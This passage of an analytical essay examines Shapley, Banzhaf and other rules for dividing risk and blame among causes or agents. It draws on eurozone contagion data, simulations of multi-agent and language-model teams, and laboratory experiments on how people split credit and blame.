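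Between the Irish bailout in November 2010 and the Portuguese one in May 2011, Greece ranked as the largest danger to Germany under the Shapley value but second to Belgium under the Banzhaf value. The Banzhaf ranking surprised Bernardi and colleagues. Afterwards the countries' contributions converged under both rules. The paper plots both sets of values as curves but has no table of them, so the size of the difference is hard to judge.

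With seven countries, the Shapley value gives a weight of 1/7 to each possible number of other distressed countries, from none to six. The Banzhaf value puts 50/64, or 78%, of its weight on groups of two, three or four others, and 1/64 each on none and six. For the ranking to reverse between the two rules, Greece must add more risk than Belgium to groups of some sizes and less to groups of others. Belgium's lead probably comes from the middle sizes, where the table depends most on the fitted model.

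Another reason to distrust Belgium's rank is that the entries are observational. They describe what to expect for Germany when certain countries are seen in distress, and the remaining countries need not be safe. A country whose prices merely move with those of a more dangerous neighbour can therefore receive a share, as the red logos did.

Bernardi and colleagues saw good reasons for using either value. Efficiency, they wrote, conveys the idea of a total amount of risk capital, the money that institutions set aside against losses, which has to be apportioned. But they added that it may help not to think of risk as "a unique object to be divided". They did not develop the remark, but capital does differ from risk in that someone has to supply all of it, so shares that add up to 80% of the required capital leave 20% unfunded. Germany's exposure to its neighbours and the 15 points in the running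 example are amounts of risk that nobody has to supply, so the case for efficiency there has to rest on the reader's wish for a chart that accounts for the whole.

### Better decisions and more blame

In simulations, researchers can change one participant's behaviour and see how this affects its share. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, did this for teams of simulated decision-makers with a shared goal. The blame to be divided is the gap between the reward the team could have earned and the reward it did earn. The value assigned to a group is the reward the team would gain if the group's members switched to their best behaviour while everyone else behaved as before.

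In terms of risk, each agent's poor behaviour is a cause, and the table lists the harm that disappears when certain causes are removed. The Shapley and Banzhaf values are the same whether a table lists the harm removed this way or the harm that the causes produce. The simplest rule in the paper assigns each agent the gain from correcting that agent alone, its leave-one-out effect.

Triantafyllou and colleagues wanted a rule to be performance-monotonic. If an agent changes its behaviour so that the team does at least as well, while the others keep theirs, its blame should not rise. They proved that no rule can combine this with efficiency, symmetry and the null player axiom. The proof is an example in which two agents each choose action 0, 1 or 2:

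- If both choose 0, the team earns nothing.
- If both choose 2, or one chooses 2 and the other 0, it earns 2.
- Any other pair of choices earns 0.9.

At first both agents choose 0. Either could raise the reward to 2 by choosing 2, so they are interchangeable and each gets a blame of 1. Then the first agent switches to 1, and the reward rises to 0.9. The reward is now the same whatever the second agent does, so the second agent is a null player. The first agent could still raise the reward to 2 by choosing 2, so it bears the whole remaining gap of 1.1. Its blame has risen from 1 to 1.1 even though its switch improved the reward.

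This argument does not rely on additivity, so replacing the Shapley value with an equal split among the causes that make a difference would not help. The new blame is a reasonable division of the remaining 1.1, because only the first agent can now close the gap, but it creates a perverse incentive. A regulator who fined AI developers according to their Shapley values could similarly punish one for adopting a weak safeguard that lowered the total risk but made a rival's precautions useless.

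The effect also appeared in a less contrived setting. Two agents steered one actor across a grid of 64 cells towards a goal worth 1 point, past cells that deducted up to half a point. One agent chose the moves, and the other could override it for a penalty of 0.05. The overriding agent planned its interventions using a model of its partner, and the experimenters varied that model's accuracy. The team did best when the model was correct. The leave-one-out rule also assigned the overriding agent its lowest blame in that case, but under either the Shapley or Banzhaf value, the agent would have received less blame with some wrong model.

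### Blame that exceeds the total

A second experiment tested how much blame each rule assigns in total. Four agents had weights of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the team earned a reward at each step only if the agents who chose the right action had enough combined weight. All four always chose the wrong one. Triantafyllou and colleagues set the required weight at 1, 7, 9 or 10, so that correcting the team's behaviour took at least one, two, three or four agents. The weights and thresholds imply these totals, as percentages of the reward that the team lost:

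| Agents who must change, at least | Leave-one-out | Banzhaf | Shapley | Average participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 400% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Two | 0% | 125% | 100% | 33% |
| Three | 0% | 75% | 100% | 13% |
| Four | 0% | 50% | 100% | 7% |

In the first row the failure requires all four agents' faults, and in the last row the faults are redundant, so the leave-one-out total is 400% in the first and zero in the last. The Banzhaf total exceeds the loss only in the second row, where the agents' Banzhaf values, in order of increasing weight, are 12.5%, 12.5%, 37.5% and 62.5%. Their Shapley values in that row are 8.3%, 8.3%, 25% and 58.3%.

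The last column shows Triantafyllou and colleagues' own rule. For every group of agents, it takes the gain the group could achieve by improving and splits it equally among the members who are not null players. It then averages over all non-empty groups. Because small groups can often achieve little, the total blame falls short of the loss. The researchers accept this in exchange for a guarantee that an agent who improves the team's result never receives more blame, provided that the same agents remain null players. In the two-agent example the set of null players changes, but the first agent's blame still falls from 1 to 0.73.

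In the running example, the rule gives misaligned AI 4.29 points, racing 3.71 and misuse 3.29. The ranking is the same as under the Shapley value, but the shares are more even and add up to only 11.29 of the 15 points. This would not help a reader of a risk chart, since causes such as racing do not respond to blame, but the rule makes more sense for dividing blame among developers.

Triantafyllou and colleagues also considered an analyst who has to estimate how the agents behave. In their simulations, Shapley values based on the best estimate typically gave an agent too much blame, and the excess grew with the uncertainty. Their cautious alternative gives each agent the lowest blame consistent with any plausible behaviour, inspired by the jurist William Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. These cautious Shapley values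 add up to less than the total, and the shortfall grows with the uncertainty. Cautious leave-one-out values fell to zero even when the estimation errors were small. An analyst who builds a risk table from expert judgment faces the same choice between shares that add up and shares that are unlikely to be too high.

All these rules assess behaviour only by its results, which can conflict with ordinary ideas of blame. The paper gives the example of a driver who ignores a stop sign but could do nothing else to avoid a crash, and a second driver who could probably have avoided it by exceeding the speed limit. Such a rule assigns more blame to the second driver, although the first broke the law.

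More recent work still uses the Shapley value for teams of agents. *MACIE* (2025) replaces the absent agents' learned behaviour with a baseline policy, lists the four axioms and describes the result as each agent's fair contribution. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025), which concerns training signals for groups of language models, calls the Shapley value the unique fair division rule for cooperative games. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites several Shapley-based schemes for dividing blame and considers cases where outcomes depend partly on chance. The 2021 impossibility result is a theorem about the axioms, so it limits any scheme that relies on them to divide blame for a team's lost reward.

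### Crashes among simulated traders

The simulations closest to catastrophic risk are those of Tang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems*. They ran groups of agents controlled by language models until something went badly wrong:

| Simulation | Agents | Average length | Extreme event | Safe action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | 10 | 33.8 steps | Unstable inflation | Work, and spend a fixed 80% |
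| Financial market | 10 | 27.2 steps | Volatile share prices | Hold all shares |
| Social network | 20 | 20.6 steps | Polarized opinions | Neither post nor react |

Each player is a single action by one agent at one step, so an average run of the economy has about 338 players. To calculate the value of a set of actions, the program replays those actions, replaces all the others with the safe action and measures the risk at the end. The baseline is the run in which every action is safe. Tang and colleagues then add up the shares by agent, step or type of action to say who caused the event, when and how.

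In an appendix, they check that their shares satisfy efficiency, symmetry, the null player axiom and linearity, and conclude that these properties guarantee an attribution that is "unique and fair". The attribution is unique only once the table is fixed. If the safe action had been to spend 60%, the entries and the shares would generally have changed, and the new shares would also have satisfied the axioms. Merging each agent's actions into a single player would generally change the shares too. The check shows that the shares obey the axioms, as Shapley values do for any table, but it gives no reason to think that the axioms are fair.

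Computing exact Shapley values for 338 actions is infeasible, so Tang and colleagues averaged over 1,000 randomly chosen orders. To test this approximation, they used runs with 4 agents and 5 steps, where 20 actions make about a million combinations and exact values are feasible. They compared the approximate and exact shares by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two sets are proportional. The similarity was between 0.66 and 0.98 with 10 orders, depending on the model and the simulation, and at least 0.99 with 1,000. The approximation therefore works well, but these tests don't show whether the Shapley value is the right thing to calculate.

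Their other main test was whether the dangerous actions get the highest shares. They replaced the 3 or 10 highest-share actions with safe ones, reran the simulation and measured how far the risk fell. They compared the Shapley value with random scores, two methods in which a language model scores the actions, and AgentTracer, a method that tests what would have happened otherwise. In the economy run by GPT-4o mini, replacing the 3 actions with the highest Shapley values lowered the risk by 36%, compared with 5% for AgentTracer's top 3.

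Across three simulations, five language models and two numbers of deleted actions, the Shapley value did best in 24 of 30 comparisons. AgentTracer did best in the other six, four of them in the social network. The count may be slightly off, because the market results for the top 3 actions are identical for GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku under all five methods, which looks like a copying error. The Shapley value failed badly once, in the economy run by Qwen-Plus, where replacing the three actions it ranked most dangerous raised the risk by 32%, though every other method did worse.

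None of the four rival methods is another way of weighting the same table. A test of the axioms would have to compare the Shapley value with the Banzhaf value, the leave-one-out effect and random-order values, all calculated from the same reruns. Even then, the deletion test would favour some rules for reasons unrelated to fairness, because it measures how much the risk falls when actions are removed from the full set. If actions were deleted one at a time, the leave-one-out effect would score best by definition. In the earlier four-cause table where the Shapley and Banzhaf values disagree, the Shapley value would score higher, because B matters more than A once all four causes are present.

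Efficiency and symmetry both affect the paper's conclusions. Tang and colleagues date the origin of an event to the step at which the running total of the shares over time passes 90% of the danger threshold. This works only because efficiency makes the shares add up to the final risk. By this measure, risk in the economy runs tended to build up long before the event, while in the social networks it built up almost at the end. But symmetry splits each joint term equally between early and late actions. A rule that followed the order of time would assign the whole term to the latest action, which could make the event seem to originate later.

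The reruns also replay the recorded actions regardless of what has changed. A trader who sold in a panic still sells even when the program has removed the cause of the panic by replacing everyone else's trades with safe ones. The shares are therefore computed as if nobody reacts to anyone else, which is an odd way to model a market crash or a race between developers.

### Combinations that nobody has observed

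The Telemark researchers could measure all four combinations because some people smoke, some work with asbestos, some do both, and some do neither. Nobody can observe a large sample of worlds with and without racing. In the running example, an observer who knew the risk before the race began (6 points, with misaligned AI and misuse present) and afterwards (15 points) could calculate racing's leave-one-out effect of 9 points.

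Racing's Shapley value also depends on the five unobserved combinations. Even if no cause ever lowers the risk, the value could be anything from 3 to 13 points. It is 3 if racing adds risk only when both other causes are present, and 13 if racing alone would create all 15 points and neither of the other causes is dangerous alone. A share therefore requires much more data than the figure that a government needs. Bernardi and colleagues used a fitted distribution to estimate the unobserved combinations. For a catastrophe that has never happened, even the 6 and the 15 would be estimates.

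A simulation can supply any entry by running that combination, so it is better than real data for studying the rules themselves. One simulated team is enough to refute the claim that the Shapley value always rewards better decisions. But the entries describe only the program, so the shares computed from a simulated race between developers would be exact only for the simulated risk. Researchers could check the program against the combinations that have actually occurred, but a program that correctly reproduced the 6 and the 15 points could still assign racing anything from 3 to 13.

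## Experiments on how people divide credit and blame

Tang and colleagues called their attribution fair because it satisfied the axioms. This assumes that a fair-minded person would accept the axioms, and experimenters can test that assumption by asking people to divide something.

Suppose three musicians can earn $900 as a trio. The first and second can earn $800 as a duo, the first and third $600, and the second and third $400, but nobody will hire a soloist. The Shapley value gives them $400, $300 and $200. De Clippel and Rozen (2020), in *Fairness through the Lens of Cooperative Game Theory*, put this problem to 85 people, mostly students, in a laboratory at Brown University. On average, the participants gave the musicians $374, $296 and $231.

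### Impartial people dividing money

The experiment had three versions, one with the musicians and two with real money. In each session of the real-money versions, three people were recipients, and each had a basket of objects, such as single shoes and bicycle parts, that were worth something only in combination with another basket. In one version the recipients earned their objects by answering quiz questions, and in the other they got the same objects at random. Everyone else saw how much each pair of recipients and all three together could earn, and divided the total among them. They did this for seven tables of earnings and received a dollar per decision, whatever they chose. The experimenters then paid the recipients according to one decision picked at random.

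Across the three versions, 286 people divided the money. De Clippel and Rozen dropped 12 who split it unequally in a table where all three recipients were identical. This excluded only 4% of the sample but removed the clearest violations of symmetry. The software required everyone to hand out the whole sum, so the experiment could not test efficiency.

Among the remaining 274 people, symmetry held on average. Interchangeable recipients got amounts that did not differ significantly in any table. To test additivity, two of the tables were identical except that the three recipients together earned $30 more in one. If people would split an extra $30 equally, additivity requires each recipient to gain $10. In the quiz version, the average amounts rose from $17.70, $11.42 and $10.88 to $27.71, $21.57 and $20.72. Of 18 such comparisons across the three versions, 15 showed no significant departure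 from additivity. But among individuals who did not simply split equally in both tables, only 55 met the $10 requirement to the dollar.

The null player axiom failed. In one table, the first two recipients could earn the full amount without the third, who added nothing to anyone:

| Version | Average given to the null player | People who gave it nothing | Weight on the Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
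| Quiz | $11.34 of $60 | 34.9% | 0.37 |
| Random baskets | $13.00 of $60 | 29.5% | 0.37 |
| Musicians | $95.44 of $600 | 27.1% | 0.61 |

The last column comes from fitting a mix of the Shapley value and the equal split to the average choices in all seven tables. The mix explained more than 97% of the variation in those averages. Applied to risk, the lower weight on the Shapley value, 0.37, would give irrelevant causes a sizeable share. If the colour of the developers' logos were added to the running example as a fourth cause, it would receive 2.4 of the 15 points.

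The average also hides a good deal of disagreement. De Clippel and Rozen matched each person to the closest of four weights:

| Version | Equal split | One third Shapley | Two thirds Shapley | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz | 38% | 27% | 24% | 5% |
| Random baskets | 51% | 16% | 15% | 11% |
| Musicians | 20% | 21% | 26% | 20% |

The pure Shapley value described at most a fifth of the participants, even in the version most favourable to it. Other solutions from cooperative game theory fitted the rest better.

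### When players can earn something alone

Nobody in those tables could earn anything alone, whereas misaligned AI and misuse each create some risk without the other. *Testing Axioms Against Human Reward Divisions in Cooperative Games* (d'Eon and Larson, 2020) reports two online experiments that included players who could earn something alone, and analyses the answers of 75 and 74 people. Participants saw what each of three fictional video-game players, each pair and the whole group could earn, then divided 60 pieces of gold among the three. They too had to hand out everything.

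In one game, player A could earn 10 alone, while B and C could earn nothing. A and B together could earn 40, A and C 10, and B and C 20. The Shapley value gives A and B 25 each and C 10, because B's contributions in pairs make up for earning nothing alone. But in the six games of this kind, most answers from participants lay between an equal split and giving everything to A. Participants put far more weight on what players could do alone than the Shapley value does, and a mix of the Shapley value and an equal split fitted their answers badly.

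Symmetry held again, in 87% of the divisions that tested it. The null player axiom held less often than before. Participants gave a null player nothing in only 11% of divisions, and many gave it 5, 10 or 15 pieces.

Additivity failed too. Some games differed only in that each player could earn 5 more alone, with the amounts for pairs and the total unchanged. The difference between two such games is a game with a total of 0 and three interchangeable players, who would each get 0, so additivity requires identical answers in both. Participants gave identical answers in 258 of 444 comparisons, but people who always split equally accounted for 182 of those. The other participants gave identical answers in only 76 of 262 comparisons, or 29%.

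Switching to Young's axioms does not reconcile these answers with the Shapley value. Strong monotonicity, combined with symmetry and efficiency, implies the Shapley value, so people who satisfy symmetry and efficiency but violate the null player axiom must also violate strong monotonicity. d'Eon and Larson found better support for a weaker condition, that a player who never contributes less than another should not receive less. It held in 89% of divisions in the first experiment and 96% in the second.

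The weaker condition doesn't determine whether misuse or racing ranks higher in the running example, because misuse adds more on its own but racing adds more once misaligned AI is present. If people read a risk table the way these participants read theirs, they would probably rank misuse higher, since it creates 2 points alone and racing creates none. The Shapley value and the leave-one-out effect are both higher for racing.

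### Blame for a team's failure

In a psychology experiment reported in *Spreading the blame* (Gerstenberg and Lagnado, 2010), 69 people counted triangles in complicated diagrams, each on a team with three computer players. One group lost a round if the four players' errors added up to too much, another if any single player was too far off, and a third if nobody gave the exact answer. After each round, participants rated every player's responsibility on a separate scale from 0 to 10.

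Gerstenberg and Lagnado compared three explanations of the ratings. One was that people simply match responsibility to the size of a player's error. Another was the leave-one-out test, which holds players fully responsible if a different answer from them would have changed the result and not responsible otherwise. The third was a rule by the computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern, which gives each player a responsibility of

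1 / (N + 1),

where N is the smallest number of changes elsewhere that would make that player decisive. Applied to the three 12-point structures, the rule gives:

| The catastrophe needs | N for each cause | Chockler–Halpern, each | Sum | Shapley value, each | Leave-one-out effect, each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three causes | 0 | 12 | 36 | 4 | 12 |
| Any two causes | 1 | 6 | 18 | 4 | 0 |
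| Any one cause | 2 | 4 | 12 | 4 | 0 |

It separates the structures that the Shapley value treats alike, but does not satisfy efficiency. It also fitted the ratings best, with a median correlation of 0.61, against 0.46 for the leave-one-out test and 0.42 for matching. It was the best explanation for 52 of the 69 participants, and matching was best for the other 17. Gerstenberg and Lagnado did not test the Shapley value.

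Later experiments allow a comparison with it. In the third experiment of Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2012), in *Finding fault*, 40 people judged a team of four that won only if D succeeded and either C succeeded or both A and B did. When all four failed, the average ratings were:

| Player | Blame, out of 20 | Percentage of all the blame | Shapley value | One fifth Shapley, four fifths equal split |
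|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 13.00 | 21.3% | 8.3% | 21.7% |
| B | 13.35 | 21.9% | 8.3% | 21.7% |
| C | 15.35 | 25.2% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| D | 19.25 | 31.6% | 58.3% | 31.7% |

The Shapley value gives the right order but greatly exaggerates the differences. Once the ratings are rescaled to percentages, a mix of four fifths equal split and one fifth Shapley value matches all of them to within half a percentage point. This is a single case, and a mix with one adjustable weight can match many patterns, but the result resembles what de Clippel and Rozen found for money.

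The blame did not sum to a fixed total. The four ratings add up to 61, three times the most that one player could get. Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013), in *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals*, conclude from their experiments that people do not just divide a fixed sum of responsibility. They compare a candidate who wins a committee vote by 11 to 0 with one who wins by 6 to 5. Intuitively, each supporter is more responsible for the narrow win, and the Chockler–Halpern rule assigns each supporter 1/6 responsibility for the 11–0 win and full responsibility for the 6–5 win.

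This is weaker evidence against efficiency than it looks. People who rate four players on four separate scales have no reason to make the ratings add up, and a rating of 19 out of 20 may mean "very much to blame" rather than "95% of the blame". The money experiments required participants to divide the whole amount, while the blame experiments never asked them to divide anything. A fair test would check whether people leave part of a total unassigned when they are allowed to.

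Zultan and colleagues also varied who failed. If B succeeded, A and C became interchangeable, because the team could then win with D and either of them. Their blame ratings were nearly equal, as symmetry requires, at 12.08 for A and 11.87 for C. C's rating had fallen from 15.35, which surprised the researchers because none of their models predicted it. The Shapley value does predict a fall, since C's share drops from 25% to 16.7%. However, it also predicts that A's share doubles, and A's rating hardly changed.

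If C succeeded instead, the team needed only D, and A's failure could not matter. In a table of the failures that actually happened, A is a null player with a share of zero, but participants still gave A 8.13 out of 20. Similarly, in an earlier experiment with 61 students, a player whose failure was harmless because a substitute had succeeded received 3.69 out of 10, compared with 5.75 when everyone failed. People therefore blame redundant contributors less, but still blame them. Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2013), in *Attributing Responsibility*, identify this as a major limitation of models that tie responsibility to making a difference.

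### Agents, instructions and background conditions

None of these experiments asked people to divide blame between an agent and a background condition such as bad weather or weak regulation. Zultan and colleagues write that their model could apply equally to physical events. But they also write that intention and foresight are known to affect judgments of responsibility, and they deliberately kept both out of their tests.

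People do consider differences in role when an experiment includes them. In *Allocating moral responsibility to multiple agents* (2020), one company made the decisions about a faulty oil rig and another installed it. Participants held the company that made the decisions more responsible. Both companies were necessary for the rig to be there, and a risk function leaves out their roles, so symmetry would split a joint term between them equally.

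Whether harm occurs also affects how people assign punishment. Keshmirian, Hemmatian and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion of punishment in collective norm violations*, gave 1,002 people short stories in which someone acted either alone or in a group of three, for example by letting a friend climb in a harness they knew to be faulty. When the friend died, participants assigned less punishment to a member of a group than to someone who acted alone, whether or not the death was intended. When an attempt to kill failed, they assigned both the same punishment. By contrast, many US states hold everyone who takes part in a felony that leads to a death fully responsible for it.

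### What carries over to a catastrophe

A risk share concerns an event that has not happened. The closest equivalent in these experiments is the failed attempts in Keshmirian and colleagues' stories, where participants did not divide the blame. But those participants were judging intentions they knew to be malicious, and racing between developers has no single intention to judge. Lagnado and colleagues come closer to risk by studying criticality, which is how important a contributor seems to the outcome before anyone has acted. They found that responsibility depends on both criticality and whether the contributor made a difference in the end. An analyst drawing up a risk chart can judge only criticality, because the outcome is not yet known.

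People's violations of the null player axiom carry over poorly to the attribution of catastrophic risk. People may give a musician who adds nothing a share of the money because they are generous, or because she turned up. They may blame a teammate for performing poorly even if it didn't change the result. These reasons don't apply to a cause of a catastrophe, which has no feelings to spare and no performance to criticize. Assigning 2.4 points to a factor that adds no risk, such as the colour of a logo, would need a different justification.

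The support for symmetry is also more limited than it appears. De Clippel and Rozen shuffled the recipients' labels in every round and hid their quiz results, so participants could only use the table to distinguish between recipients. The dispute about racing and misaligned AI is about factors that the table leaves out.

People's emphasis on solo performance seems more likely to carry over, since it may reflect how they read a table of combinations more than what they think players deserve. But this is uncertain, because d'Eon and Larson's participants divided a game's loot, which one of them said players usually split evenly regardless of contribution. The researchers suggest that people might give more calculated answers when dividing losses or costs. The outcomes in these experiments were also all certain, so nobody had to divide a probability.

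### Whether behaviour can refute an axiom

A defender of the axioms can accept all these results and still argue that an axiom may be right even if people break it. Many people make mistakes with percentages, but nobody revises arithmetic because of it. Theorists do judge the axioms by argument. For example, *Coalitional Manipulations and Immunity of the Shapley Value* (2023) describes additivity as a desirable technical property whose normative appeal is "arguably weaker" than that of the other axioms, and it does not base this ranking on experiments.

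The reply is more convincing for some violations than for others. Participants who changed their answers because every player could earn 5 more alone were probably using a shortcut, and might well drop it if they saw their two answers side by side. Those who gave a null player 5 or 10 pieces of gold seem to have done so deliberately. They could see that the player contributed nothing, and they chose a small round amount instead of an equal share. That is a different view of fairness, and calling it an error assumes the null player axiom, which the reply is supposed to defend.

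Dismissing these choices as irrelevant also means giving up the argument that the Shapley value is right because any fair-minded person would accept its axioms. Each axiom then needs its own defense. Additivity has one in the case of risk, however people divide gold, because it ensures that averaging the shares from several experts' tables gives the same result as computing shares from the average of the tables.

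The participants in these studies gave their first reactions and never had to choose between their answer and an axiom it broke. Researchers could offer that choice by asking people to divide a risk among causes that are not people, explaining the axioms that their answers break, and recording whether they change the answer or reject the axiom.
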